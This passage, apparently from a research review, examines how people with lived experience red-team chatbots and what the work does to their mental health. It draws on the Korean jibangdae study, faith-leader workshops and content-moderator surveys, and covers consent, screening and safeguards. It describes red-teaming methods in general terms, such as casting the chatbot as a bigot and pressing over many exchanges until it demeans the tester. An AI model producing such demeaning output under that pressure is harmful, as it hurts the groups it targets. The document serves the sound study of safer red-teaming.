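Much of what the participants noticed came from their religious learning. One saw that the order of information in a reply could leave readers thinking that Jews had killed Jesus. Another objected to a reply that presented a doctrine as Christian when the participant considered it heretical. A priest and a rabbi on the same team found that ChatGPT would pray for the priest but not for the rabbi. Some participants also had lived experience of attacks on their communities. One participant's congregation had suffered a shooting, which the participant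 linked partly to the congregation's prominence in Google's search results. The group tested whether ChatGPT would help someone plan violence against a place of worship.

The leaders also changed how the organisers sorted scenarios. The organisers began the workshop by dividing users into benign and malicious. Participants found this too simple, since someone without malice can ask a hateful question out of ignorance or plan something dangerous out of sincere belief, such as spending all their money because they think the world is about to end.

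To see whether the problems were common, Lutz and Weyl ran 671 related prompts through GPT-4o and scored the replies with a Microsoft content filter, which flagged 13% of them. It did not flag the reply to a user who planned to max out credit cards before the rapture, or to one who heard Jesus's voice and rejected the idea that this was mental illness. Like DisaBench's classifiers, the filter was a weak baseline, because it detects only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A psychiatrist, or someone who had recovered from psychosis, might have recognised the problem with the second reply as quickly as a priest would.

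Táíwò's warning applies to faith leaders who stand in for ordinary believers, because their position makes them unlike many of the people they speak for. They complained that ChatGPT did not direct users to faith leaders, and one team wanted replies to end with "strong advice to consult a scholar". This may be good advice for someone who is grieving, but it could be dangerous for a woman whose minister is abusing her or a gay teenager who fears exposure in the congregation. The leaders did consider such people, and tested prompts about sexuality and about abusers who use religion to justify themselves. But they saw these situations as people a victim might turn to, and worried that chatbots would keep leaders who could report abuse from hearing about it.

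The workshop included no ordinary congregants who could have disagreed with the leaders' preference, which became part of a measurement. One of Lutz and Weyl's automated scorers checked whether replies referred users to other people for help. Only 22.7% did, and nearly a third of those left out faith communities, which the researchers counted as a further failing. Someone who had escaped an abusive congregation might prefer the replies that left them out. For testing purposes, faith leaders are best regarded as professional experts in pastoral care, some of whom have also lived through attacks on their faith. Their views on where a frightened person should go for help need endorsement from congregants, though their findings on doctrine do not.

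### Dividing the four tasks

Defining harm requires both survivors and professionals, because each group leaves things out. Prakash and colleagues took their criteria from published work and acknowledge that they did not check them with survivors or practitioners. Survivors commented that a reply can be correct but too long for a frightened person to use, a problem that the three criteria experts applied did not cover. For eating disorders, former patients and clinicians should probably define harm together. Giving people who are still ill a veto like the one DisaBench gave its disabled contributors would be risky, because they might remove the most dangerous category.

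People close to a harm are well suited to making AI systems fail because they know the wording people use, the household and what the other person is likely to do next. They don't always have to be present, as Wang and colleagues' use of forum posts shows. Professionals can add a wider range of scenarios, including some based on patients who are too ill to take part.

Who should judge a reply depends on what knowledge the question requires. A technician can establish whether spyware survives a reset, and a clinician can say whether a calorie target is dangerous. Survivors should judge whether someone who shares a phone plan with an abuser could follow the advice. Developers should ask these questions separately, because a reply with a serious error could still get a good overall rating for its reassuring tone.

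Deciding what to fix is harder, because the two groups' findings can conflict. Adding everything the experts found missing would make replies longer, with more steps and warnings, but survivors already found many replies too long. Experts can identify which omission is most likely to get someone hurt, while survivors can say how much they would read before giving up. Prakash and colleagues suggest attaching each warning to the advice it concerns instead of opening every answer with a general one. They have not tested this, but a developer could give survivors both versions and then ask them what they would do first.

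## What the work does to participants' mental health

Many people find it upsetting to draw on their own painful experiences to red team a chatbot. In their *jibangdae* study, Kim and colleagues measured participants' state of mind just before and just after the 45 minutes of red teaming. Distress rose sharply, and participants expected more prejudice from other people afterward. Nobody knows how long such effects last. Trauma researchers have asked tens of thousands of people about terrible experiences and mostly found moderate distress and little regret about taking part, but their participants were answering questions rather than provoking insults from a chatbot.

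### Before and after one session

Participants rated their current distress from 0 to 100 and answered questionnaires about their emotions, self-esteem and group. The table gives the results for the six main measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Change | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | How distressed the person feels at that moment | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative affect | Strength of unpleasant emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
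| Stigma consciousness | How far the person expects others to look down on *jibangdae* graduates | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | How the person regards the group and their place in it | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | How the person regards themselves | Not significant | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive affect | Strength of pleasant emotions | Not significant | 0.08 | 0.708 |

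The effect size, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The last two values in the table were calculated with an equivalent formula, the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants. For distress, this gives 4.81 ÷ √20 = 1.08. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 participants would have finished more distressed than they started. But d measures how consistent a change was, not how large, so an average rise of 10 points with a standard deviation of 9 gives about the same d as a rise of 40 points with a standard deviation of 37.

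On the collective self-esteem questionnaire, participants' sense of how other people value their group fell (d = 0.49), as did their sense of being worthy members of it (d = 0.61). Scores on the other two parts, which measure participants' own opinion of the group and its importance to their identity, did not change significantly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that individual self-esteem stayed stable, perhaps because participants protected themselves psychologically, but the data are too limited to support this. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations to a fall of about 0.7, so individual self-esteem may have fallen as much as collective self-esteem did. Participants who reported making more effort also tended to lose more self-esteem (r = −0.58), so those who tried hardest may have lost self-esteem even if the average was stable. However,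 this correlation is very imprecise because it is based on 20 people.

The researchers made ten before-and-after comparisons, counting the four parts of collective self-esteem separately. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A common and rather strict remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. The p-values for distress and negative affect are well below this threshold, the one for stigma consciousness is right at it, and those for collective self-esteem and its parts are all above it. The fall in collective self-esteem is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

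The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because some of the distress could have come from doing a hard, unfamiliar task under time pressure. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and their frustration at 5.75, and the more frustrated they were, the more their negative affect rose (r = 0.54). Researchers could separate the causes by having one group try to extract a password from the chatbot and another group, of outsiders, attack the *jibangdae* stereotype. Participants also knew that the content might upset them and answered the same questions twice, so they could probably guess what the researchers expected. Still, tiredness and frustration alone would not obviously make people expect more prejudice.

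Participants completed the second set of questionnaires straight after the task, before a breathing exercise and a debriefing, so their answers may reflect how they felt near their worst. The researchers did not measure anyone again. They offered free counselling for a week, and no one reported lasting distress. This is somewhat reassuring, but Gillespie and colleagues warn against treating unused help as proof that nobody needed it. They think the organisers of the DEF CON exercise made this mistake when no one visited the on-call therapists.

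Five of the 20 participants reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion, a feeling that the future might not turn out well, and passive acceptance of what the chatbot said about them. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The rate would probably have been higher if the researchers had not screened for signs of trauma.

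### How the distress arises

An attack succeeded when the chatbot demeaned people like the participant, so doing well at the task meant getting hurt. Generic red teamers also succeed by getting nasty output, but it is usually about other people. One woman said the replies made her sad about her own reality, but she was proud of having carried out a complete attack. Another had "succeeded in the attack too well" and was angry about it. Some participants at first laughed at how blunt the chatbot was, but their amusement faded as the replies began to resemble things people had said to them.

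Participants often had to write as someone who despised them. One felt guilty about doing this, and about presenting other graduates' experiences as her own. Moral injury is psychologists' term for the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teamers are at greater risk of moral injury than content moderators because they help to create harmful material rather than just reading it. The paper calls this work "interactional labor".

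Pendse and colleagues collected no new data and relied on comparisons with other kinds of work. Some of these are distant, such as the higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) symptoms among US veterans who killed people in war. A closer comparison is with actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees, some of whom began to have similar symptoms. The most useful comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text. Knowing that a chatbot has no feelings may therefore not protect a tester from distress. None of these comparisons involves people who write an insult and are also its target.

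A failed attack can also hurt testers, because they may have to relive their experiences even if the model never insults them. One man in the Korean study kept drawing on his own experiences to steer the chatbot but never got it to say what he wanted. He described the shame of trying to make it acknowledge that he was "somehow inferior", which he had to argue over and over even though the chatbot did not agree. Other participants found refusals comforting, and one felt more relieved when her attacks failed than when they succeeded.

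Some participants also felt that the chatbot spoke for society. One said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from what people secretly think. Another suspected it was adding up the majority's opinions. When the chatbot cited statistics or laid out a systematic argument, a third felt "overpowered by logic", and some participants briefly wondered whether the stereotype was true.

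This is partly right, because models do learn from what people write. But a chatbot playing a bigot shows only that it can imitate one, often because participants assigned it that role, and not how many of their colleagues agree. Kim and colleagues blame the confusion partly on participants' limited knowledge of how AI works. If they are right, that limited knowledge could help explain why stigma consciousness rose. The rise is also the effect most likely to outlast the session. A bad mood usually passes, but people who have come to believe that their colleagues secretly look down on them may carry that belief back to work.

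The man who felt ashamed and the woman who heard the whole world speaking were the two participants who had given the lowest possible rating for their discomfort with the stereotype. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that people who say a stereotype doesn't bother them will find the work easy.

### What participants gained

Most participants nevertheless spoke well of the experience and said they would do it again. Educational prejudice is a sensitive subject in South Korea, and many had rarely had a safe place to talk about it. They were also curious, and Kim and colleagues compare the appeal to finding out what people say about you behind your back. One woman said the session motivated her to show other graduates of regional universities that they could succeed even if they started late.

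Others valued what they had learned about AI. One participant had thought of it only as a source of help, "never as something to be attacked". Another had expected the chatbot to resist and was surprised by how readily it complied. Several planned to trust chatbots less or to follow AI legislation. The woman who had felt the whole world speaking to her thought schools should make red teaming compulsory.

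Many participants also felt that their pain had served a purpose. One said the process was definitely hurtful, but that "these wounds have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical. Kim and colleagues suggest that using a private hurt to help others may have protected participants' self-esteem. This is plausible, but the protection depends on participants believing that someone will use what they find. If a developer encourages that belief and then ignores the findings, it has misled people into accepting the pain.

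The evidence of benefits is weaker than the evidence of distress. Participants described the benefits in interviews with the researchers who had run the sessions, which may have encouraged them to be polite. No questionnaire measured their sense of agency before and after, and their positive affect stayed flat, though one might expect it to rise if they felt proud. The accounts of benefits may still be true. Participants described their shame and anger in the same interviews, and it would be inconsistent to believe only those descriptions. The accounts suggest that a person can be hurt by the work and still be glad to have done it.

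### Professional red teamers and content moderators

Red teaming can also distress people who are not attacking stereotypes about themselves. Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a partner at a law firm, described their own red teaming in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. They wrote about an image of a dead face held up by its hair, which they expected to remember "for way too long". They also worried about what their success suggested about them, since a more sinister imagination makes for better work. WBUR (2024) said in its introduction to an interview with them that the work could be "grueling and traumatic".

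First-hand accounts like these cannot show how common such reactions are. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Their paper, *AURA*, reports that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. One interviewee found it reassuring to use prompts from a prepared list, because "I didn't come up with this". Testers who build prompts from their own memories cannot reassure themselves in this way.

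The survey results are less alarming than the interviews. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good (3.46 out of 5) and seldom had nightmares or intrusive thoughts (2.56 out of 7). Pendse and colleagues cite this study and press reports when they write that red teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD. Some red teamers may report these problems, but the survey included only nine of them and does not show that the problems are common.

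Respondents who spent more hours a week with harmful content slept worse (r = 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (r = 0.43). This pattern fits what researchers have found among content moderators, though poor sleep could have other causes. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which more frequent exposure was associated with greater distress, and Gillespie and colleagues note that moderators have developed PTSD. The red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked with such content for a median of 15 hours a week, equal to twenty of the Korean sessions.

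Moderators' experiences are an imperfect guide to how severely testers might be affected. Many moderators review footage of real violence or child abuse, which is likely to affect people differently from a chatbot's remarks about universities. But those remarks are about the tester. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted diverse teams, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about yourself "can have a long-term effect on you". Nobody appears to have followed such testers long enough to know whether it does.

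Employers also influence who bears the burden. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, reports that most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. According to one woman, managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained of its effects or left. Managers saw the women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one workplace, but a similar pattern could arise when testers are chosen for lived experience. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies may rely unfairly on their minority employees. A company that considers its only black tester the best judge of racist output, for example, may send all of it to that person.

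### Evidence from trauma and suicide research

Ethics committees have long worried that asking people about trauma will harm them. In *Does it hurt to ask?*, Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015) pooled results from 73,959 participants in 70 samples. Taking part caused some immediate distress, but it was not extreme. People with a history of trauma or with PTSD felt more distress, particularly in studies that used interviews. Participants generally found the experience positive and did not regret it, whatever their history.

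In *Participation in Trauma Research*, Griffin, Resick and colleagues studied 430 survivors of domestic violence, rape or physical assault and found that the vast majority tolerated the research very well. In a more demanding study, *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents*, Resick and colleagues assessed 100 women with PTSD for three to four hours a day over three days. Only 8% found the questionnaires distressing or very distressing, while 53% found talking about the trauma so, and 95% were willing to go through a similar assessment again. These women were seeking therapy, so they had more reason than most people to put up with the discomfort.

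Averages can hide a minority who are badly affected. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distress or other unwelcome effects from trauma research, though the middle half of the results ranged from 4% to 50%. The 25% isn't comparable to the five in 20 whose reactions worried Kim and colleagues, because the two figures count different things. According to *The ethics of doing nothing*, the distress that trauma research causes usually fades quickly.

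Two reviews found no significant harm from asking people about suicide, despite a common fear that it will make them more likely to consider it. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 studies. *What's the harm in asking?* combined eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress.

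Like *STAR*, these studies may have been too small to detect a real difference. To address this problem, Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues decided in advance in *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?* that any effect smaller than d = 0.2 would not matter, then tested whether their data ruled out anything larger. In their first experiment, 337 people answered questions about depression and anxiety and neutral questions. The sensitive questions raised distress by only 0.10. In the second, with 871 people, the effect of questions about trauma symptoms was also within the limit.

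Kim and colleagues' figure for distress, 1.08, is more than ten times Paing and colleagues' 0.10. The comparison is rough, because Paing and colleagues studied volunteers from the general public and subtracted the effect of answering any survey at all, whereas the Korean figure includes the effect of everything in 45 minutes of hard work. Even with generous allowances for these differences, red teaming seems to have upset people far more than a questionnaire does.

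### From interviews to attacks

Trauma research shows that a task can distress people without injuring them, and this lesson does apply to red teaming. Women who found it very painful to talk about their trauma still wanted to take part again, and so did most of the Korean participants. An organiser who turned away every survivor because the work might upset them would override a choice that many survivors make knowingly and do not regret. The research also suggests that organisers who admit people with PTSD should expect more distress than Kim and colleagues saw in their screened group.

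The explanation for why trauma research is usually safe applies less well to red teaming. In *Study* (2015), the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's summary of the meta-analysis for general readers, David DiLillo points out that participants can stop whenever they like, are somewhere safe, and face no actual threat. Participants in the Korean study could also stop at any time with full pay, though an employee may find it harder to refuse. But a chatbot that demeans its tester produces a new insult rather than only asking about old ones.

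*The LifeStories project*, a follow-up of people who had lived in Swiss care institutions as infants, hints that this difference matters. The researchers arranged counselling for six people, about 5% of the group, and five of them needed it after looking at archived information from the original study. Finding unexpected material may be harder than telling a familiar story, but six people are too few to be sure.

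A good interviewer slows down or changes the subject when someone becomes upset, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants pressed on when a reply hurt. They were also talking to a machine that they had often told to be cruel. Anna Jaffe, who led the meta-analysis, notes that treatment for PTSD often involves speaking about the event, so disclosure may help. But it seems unlikely to help much when the replies are contemptuous.

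Another gap is repeated exposure, since most of this research concerns a single survey or a short series of interviews. One exception is a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues, summarised in National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, which found that screening children repeatedly did not increase their suicidal thoughts. But red teamers often try to make each of the AI system's replies worse than the last, while screening questions do not get harsher with repetition.

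Asking people whether they regret taking part may also miss the harm that Kim and colleagues' results suggest. A participant who leaves convinced that most people secretly despise her might be grateful for learning what she believes is the truth, and so say that she has no regrets and would gladly return. Researchers would notice the change only if they measured her beliefs about other people, preferably again some weeks later.

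The reassuring evidence therefore applies more to some testing tasks than to others. The survivors who rated chatbots' advice about abusive partners were doing something close to an ordinary survey, so trauma research is a reasonable guide to their risk, but it is a poor guide for someone who spends weeks making a chatbot insult people like her. The nearest evidence for that kind of work comes from one 45-minute experiment and from content moderators, who do not have to write the abuse themselves.

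## Consent, screening and ways to reduce exposure

Red-teaming participants can consent only to a process, because nobody knows in advance what a chatbot will say. The same prompt may produce a refusal the first time and an insult the second, and testers deliberately try to draw out more extreme replies. The process includes the kind of task, the range of likely replies, the known effects on earlier participants and the terms for leaving. Organisers have to describe it well enough for people to decide whether to take part, then ask for their consent again once they have experienced some of it.

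### Agreeing to the unpredictable

In the *jibangdae* study, Kim and colleagues told people about the risk at three points. Their recruitment notice said that the content might be offensive about applicants' educational background. Applicants then received more detail and agreed to it before enrolling. At the start of the session, a researcher explained the consent form aloud and continued only with people who agreed again.

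Crowdworkers often get little warning about harmful content. *Locating Risk* (2025) draws on interviews with 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks involving such content, including adversarial prompting. One relied on keywords such as "toxicity" to hint at the content. Another mentioned only that there might be sensitive or controversial material, while a third warned workers that they might feel fear and depression.

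A good consent form would be more specific than any of these. It could include figures from the Korean results, such as the attack success rate and the fact that researchers recommended follow-up support for one in four participants. For a different harm, staff could run a pilot to see how bad the replies get. The form should also mention effects that people would not guess, such as expecting more prejudice from others afterwards.

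Kim and colleagues want organisers to describe the benefits too, such as learning about AI and helping one's community. This is fair if the consent form presents them as benefits that some earlier participants reported. But the researchers also suggest that motivated people may do more accurate work, which gives organisers a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

Even with accurate figures, a person cannot be sure how she will react. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of crowdsourcing platforms. One worker realised only after a task had shown her a violent fight that she never wanted to see people getting injured. Another had grown used to harmful content, and a task designer worried that such work numbs people to their own distress. A person's first consent is therefore partly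 a guess, so organisers need to renew it during the work. They could ask again after a short practice, whenever the type of harm changes and before each new session.

One designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* pauses the task partway through, tells workers how far they have got and asks whether they want to go on. Another assures workers that quitting will not count against them, but those who quit lose their pay, so asking them again whether they want to continue would offer little real choice.

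### What content warnings do

Trigger warnings are notices that upcoming material may distress people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the results of experiments on them. According to *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the work, the analysis covered 12 studies, most of which included some trauma survivors. In nine studies, warnings made no difference to how distressed people felt after seeing the material, and in five, they made people more anxious beforehand. Warnings did not lead people to avoid the material, and Bridgland and colleagues say that in some circumstances they may have made people more likely to look at it.

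Results from daily life are similar. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the trigger warnings they saw. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning went on to view the content, mostly out of curiosity. People with more PTSD symptoms were no more likely to avoid the content.

The wording of a warning may matter, however. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which 143 healthy adults watched a 12-minute film of violence and a fatal car crash. Some first read a detailed warning, some a vague one and the rest only an age restriction. The three groups felt equally anxious afterwards, but over the next three days the people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one. This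 is a single experiment, but a specific warning is no harder to write than a vague one.

Testers with lived experience often work from their own memories. Flinders University's *Trigger warnings may prolong bad memories* suggests that warning people before they recall a bad event from their own lives may prolong its effect on them. In the experiment, 209 people recalled such an event and then recalled it again two weeks later.

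Organisers still have to tell people the risks. The experiments tested whether warnings protect people, and participants are entitled to the information even if warnings do not protect them. But an organiser cannot assume that everyone who would be badly affected will read the form and drop out. Paid testers have even less reason to drop out than social media users have to skip a post, because those users lose nothing by skipping it.

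### The seven excluded applicants

If warnings don't lead vulnerable people to exclude themselves, an organiser may decide to exclude them. Kim and colleagues gave applicants a standard questionnaire about trauma symptoms and turned away anyone who scored on any item about hyperarousal, a state of being constantly on edge. They were looking for signs such as disturbed sleep, numbness and hypervigilance. Seven of the 117 people who had expressed interest met this criterion.

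The first argument for protecting these seven is that the organiser would be causing the exposure. Someone who already sleeps badly because of an insult would spend 45 minutes trying to make a machine repeat it, mainly for other people's benefit. Some symptoms could also make it harder to stop in time, since a person who feels numb may not notice that she is becoming distressed.

Red teaming may distress applicants with symptoms, but distress is not the same as injury, and nearly all the women with PTSD in one demanding trauma study were willing to take part again. This is a better argument for including these applicants than the fact that they face the stereotype anyway, possibly from the same chatbot and without a counsellor watching, because in ordinary life they do not keep asking for a crueller version. They may not notice when to stop, but people without symptoms also misjudge their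 reactions, including the two participants who had said the *jibangdae* stereotype did not bother them.

Respect for adults' choices is a reason to admit the seven. People may reasonably accept some pain for a cause they care about, and they may have been told too often that what happened to them makes them unfit to make decisions. Excluding them could also weaken the test. A graduate who lies awake over the stereotype may know which reassuring phrase from a chatbot would make the night worse, which someone who recovered years ago may have forgotten.

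An organiser can respect people's choices without offering every task to everyone who wants it. Money also complicates the choice. One crowdworker in Qian and colleagues' study said many others don't care whether a task is sensitive and just want to "do it and collect their money". Taking a task for the money is still a decision, and an organiser who overrode it would be denying a poor person income. But that motive is a reason to make the work safer before relying on people's willingness to do it.

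The dispute also rests on the assumption that screening works, and the Korean figures suggest that it may miss most of the people who react badly. If all 117 applicants completed the questionnaire, and the 110 who passed would have reacted like the 20 who took part, then a quarter of the 110, about 27, would have had worrying reactions. Even if all seven excluded applicants would also have reacted badly, the screen would have caught only 7 of about 34, or roughly a fifth. Because the rate among participants is uncertain, this share could be anywhere from about 11% to 42%, but even at 42% most of the people at risk would have passed.

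A screening question about the particular harm might work better than one about general symptoms. Participants who were more satisfied with their university had smaller rises in distress (r = −0.45), but with only 20 people, the true correlation could be close to zero.

Organisers could avoid much of the dilemma by using screening to assign tasks rather than to exclude people. Kim and colleagues could have invited the seven to describe situations in which the stereotype hurts, with a counsellor present, and had someone else attack the chatbot. The risks would then have been closer to those of an ordinary trauma interview.

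### Safeguards and their evidence

Kim and colleagues used several safeguards at once and acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of any of them. Most of the evidence on individual safeguards comes from content moderators.

Time limits are meant to reduce exposure. The Korean sessions lasted 45 minutes but still upset people. *DisaBench* capped annotation sessions at 60 to 90 minutes. Feffer and colleagues, who reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, found limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks. Nobody seems to have compared different limits, and a limit on each session does little to protect someone who does several a day.

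Paying people in full even if they stop early removes a financial reason to continue. Kim and colleagues promised this, and one participant stopped ten minutes early. No experiment has tested whether this promise makes people more willing to stop. The promise also cannot remove other pressures, such as wanting to finish or not wanting to let the researchers down.

Some organisers let people refuse categories of content. *DisaBench*'s annotators could flag categories that affected them badly and pass them to colleagues. This too is untested, and it relies on people knowing their limits. Broad categories work poorly because a filter for "sensitive content" hides mild tasks along with severe ones. Among the workers Qian and colleagues interviewed, some wanted filters for specific topics, while others preferred to decide task by task because filters could leave them with less work. Refusals may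 also remove the knowledge that people were recruited for. *DisaBench* had only four annotators, so if the one with low vision had handed back a category about blindness, someone with a different disability would have had to judge it.

Live monitoring is meant to catch distress that participants miss or hide. In the Korean study, researchers trained in counselling psychology watched over video and could end the session. Nobody has measured how much distress such observers catch, and shame is easy to hide on a video call. In crowdsourced work, short, vague answers can be a cruder sign of distress. One designer in *Locating Risk* noticed more of them after failing to warn workers adequately, and suspected that the content had put them off. But such answers come only after the worker has seen the material, and boredom also produces short answers.

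Debriefing can help people stop dwelling on the task. Kim and colleagues offered a five-minute breathing exercise, then told participants that discomfort was a natural response and that the stereotype reflected a social problem, not their own inadequacy. Participants completed the last questionnaires before the debriefing, so the results can't show whether it helped. A third round of questionnaires afterwards would have been an easy way to check, though any improvement could have been due to the passage of time alone.

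Pendse and colleagues recommend "de-roling", which actors use to separate themselves from a character. A red teamer might think of the bigot she has played as another person, or keep a separate computer profile for testing. Actors' experience makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it with red teamers. Evidence on relaxing breaks is mixed. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which pleasant videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. It also cites another in which cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text, which is closer to what a chatbot produces.

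Later counselling is for reactions that last or appear only after the session. Kim and colleagues offered it for a week in the Korean study, although they note that reactions may emerge late. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of moderators in which those with access to mental health services were less distressed, but those who used the services were not. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising them or having their employer find out, so an organiser should use an independent service and tell participants plainly what the service will keep private.

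In the same survey, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Talking may have reduced their distress, or less distressed moderators may have talked more. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former moderators to support red teamers. Someone recruited for one online session has no colleagues to talk to, so the organiser would have to introduce participants to each other and write confidentiality terms that allow them to discuss the work.

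Finally, Kim and colleagues propose counting safe replies as successes, so that participants don't have to be demeaned to do well. The idea is promising because some participants had found refusals comforting, but it remains untested. Refusals might not comfort everyone, as one participant complained, "When the same 'safe' answer keeps repeating, it just feels hypocritical." Counting them as successes could also change what a test finds, as other changes to instructions seem to do, because a tester who gets credit for the first refusal has less reason to try again. An organiser could instead give credit for any well-documented attempt, whatever the chatbot says, so that testers aren't rewarded for getting hurt or for giving up.

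### Designs that reduce exposure

An organiser can also change the task so that participants see less of the harmful output, but each way of doing this makes less use of what they know.

Participants might write scenarios for other people to run. *DisaBench* came close to this, since its team based prompts on failures that workshop participants had described. The main drawback is that participants no longer choose the follow-up messages. In the Korean study, an attack took an average of 6.7 exchanges and as many as 26, and participants used their own discomfort to decide where to press. An outsider running the same scenario may stop at a polite first reply. The runner could describe that reply to the participant in a sentence and ask what to say next, which would recover some of the participant's knowledge but take more time. The runner still reads everything, and if software runs the attacks,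 so do the people who review the output.

Organizers could also filter or soften outputs before participants judge them. *HateBuffer* tested this with 80 people who moderated 100 hateful comments for a fictional news site. Some saw comments with the target group hidden, some saw milder paraphrases, and some saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original. A control group saw the comments unchanged. Participants said in interviews that the changes cushioned them, but they reported no less fatigue or negative emotion than the control group. The groups averaged 20 people, so a comparison between two of them had an 80% chance of detecting a large benefit, of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Softening might therefore help more than the results suggest.

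The groups were about equally accurate, at 75% to 80%, but people who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe. This is a serious loss for red teaming, because a developer often needs to know how bad a reply is, and the exact wording may be what makes it harmful. Hiding which group a reply targets would also defeat the purpose of asking members of that group. Choosing which replies to withhold is difficult too. The trial protocol *Impact of receiving recorded mental health recovery narratives on quality of life* has a second person check which stories need a content warning, because raters interpret the same story differently. Participants may still meet a subtle harm unprepared if the person filtering doesn't recognise it, and they can't judge harms that are filtered out unnecessarily.

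Researchers can avoid exposing new participants by using what people have already published about their experiences. The forum questions in the eating disorder study described earlier preserved slang that a clinician might not have known. But the researchers could not ask the writers what they meant or what they thought of the chatbot's answers, and the questions did not represent people who never post. The writers also had not agreed to take part, so researchers should paraphrase posts that readers could find with a search engine.

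Testers may also work through a persona written in the third person. In Deng and colleagues' study, one practitioner said that writing this way made the work feel "more like an experiment". When practitioners wrote about themselves, they mentioned hobbies, upbringing and work. In the third person they focused on skills, and one invented a spy called Jake who spoke three languages. A survivor who writes in the third person may keep her distance but leave out ordinary details that only she would have supplied, and she still has to read the system's replies. The study had only 11 practitioners and didn't measure distress, so it can't show that the distance protects anyone.

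### A test of replies about self-harm

Suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot responds to adults who self-harm. One platform representative told Qian and colleagues that self-harm tasks should go only to an "expert" population, such as people whose counter-terrorism work has accustomed them to disturbing content. These people may be well prepared for graphic material but may not know how a person who self-harms would talk to a chatbot. The plan proposed below draws on the knowledge of people who have self-harmed while limiting exposure, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

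The company first divides the test in two. Clinicians and trained staff check whether the chatbot gives out self-harm methods or helps people hide injuries, since those replies are the most dangerous to read and their harm is usually obvious. People with lived experience focus on conversations where the harm is less obvious. For example, a chatbot might congratulate a user on two months without self-harm so warmly that she feels unable to admit a relapse.

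Staff recruit 12 adults through charities and peer groups, using a notice that names the subject and describes the two tasks, writing scenarios and judging replies. A clinician then speaks to each applicant about recent self-harm, current urges, suicidal thoughts and whom they would call if they became upset. Anyone in immediate danger gets help and does not take part. One applicant last hurt herself five weeks ago, has a therapist and badly wants to take part. She and the clinician agree that she will describe scenarios in an interview but not read any replies. Staff still learn from her how people in her position write now, but they don't get her judgment of the replies.

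The consent form gives examples of mild and severe replies but leaves out methods of self-harm. It says that some participants may feel urges to hurt themselves, that anyone can stop and still receive full pay, and that the clinician will contact emergency services if someone's life is at risk. Because sessions are online, staff also record where each participant is and a number to call.

In the hour-long first session, participants each invent a character and describe three conversations the character might have. To keep everyday detail, staff ask what time it is, who else is at home and what the character is afraid the chatbot will say. Staff then run each scenario several times, because the chatbot's replies vary, and ask the participant who wrote it for follow-up messages as they go. A clinician removes any methods from the transcripts and marks each cut so that participants know something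 is missing.

Before the second session, participants read two sample replies and decide again whether to continue. Those who continue judge a mix of replies, some that staff consider good and some that staff consider bad. This spares participants from reading only harmful replies and shows how often they object to harmless ones. They see a one-sentence summary of each reply first and choose whether to open the full text. They get the same credit for a reasoned verdict of "safe" as for one of "harmful".

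The clinician stays on the call throughout, and participants can ask for a break by private message. If people reacted as they did in the Korean study, about three of the 12 would need follow-up, and there would be a 97% chance that at least one would need it (1 − 0.75¹²), so the company should book the counselling before it starts recruiting. A different harm and a gentler task could change these figures a lot.

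At the end of each session, participants stop playing the character and talk about something else. They can also meet the others in a group that the clinician runs. Staff ask about distress and urges before the session, after the debriefing, the next day, a week later and a month later, and counselling is available throughout that month. If anyone reports hurting themselves, the company suspends the remaining sessions until a clinician from outside the project has spoken to that person and reviewed the plan.

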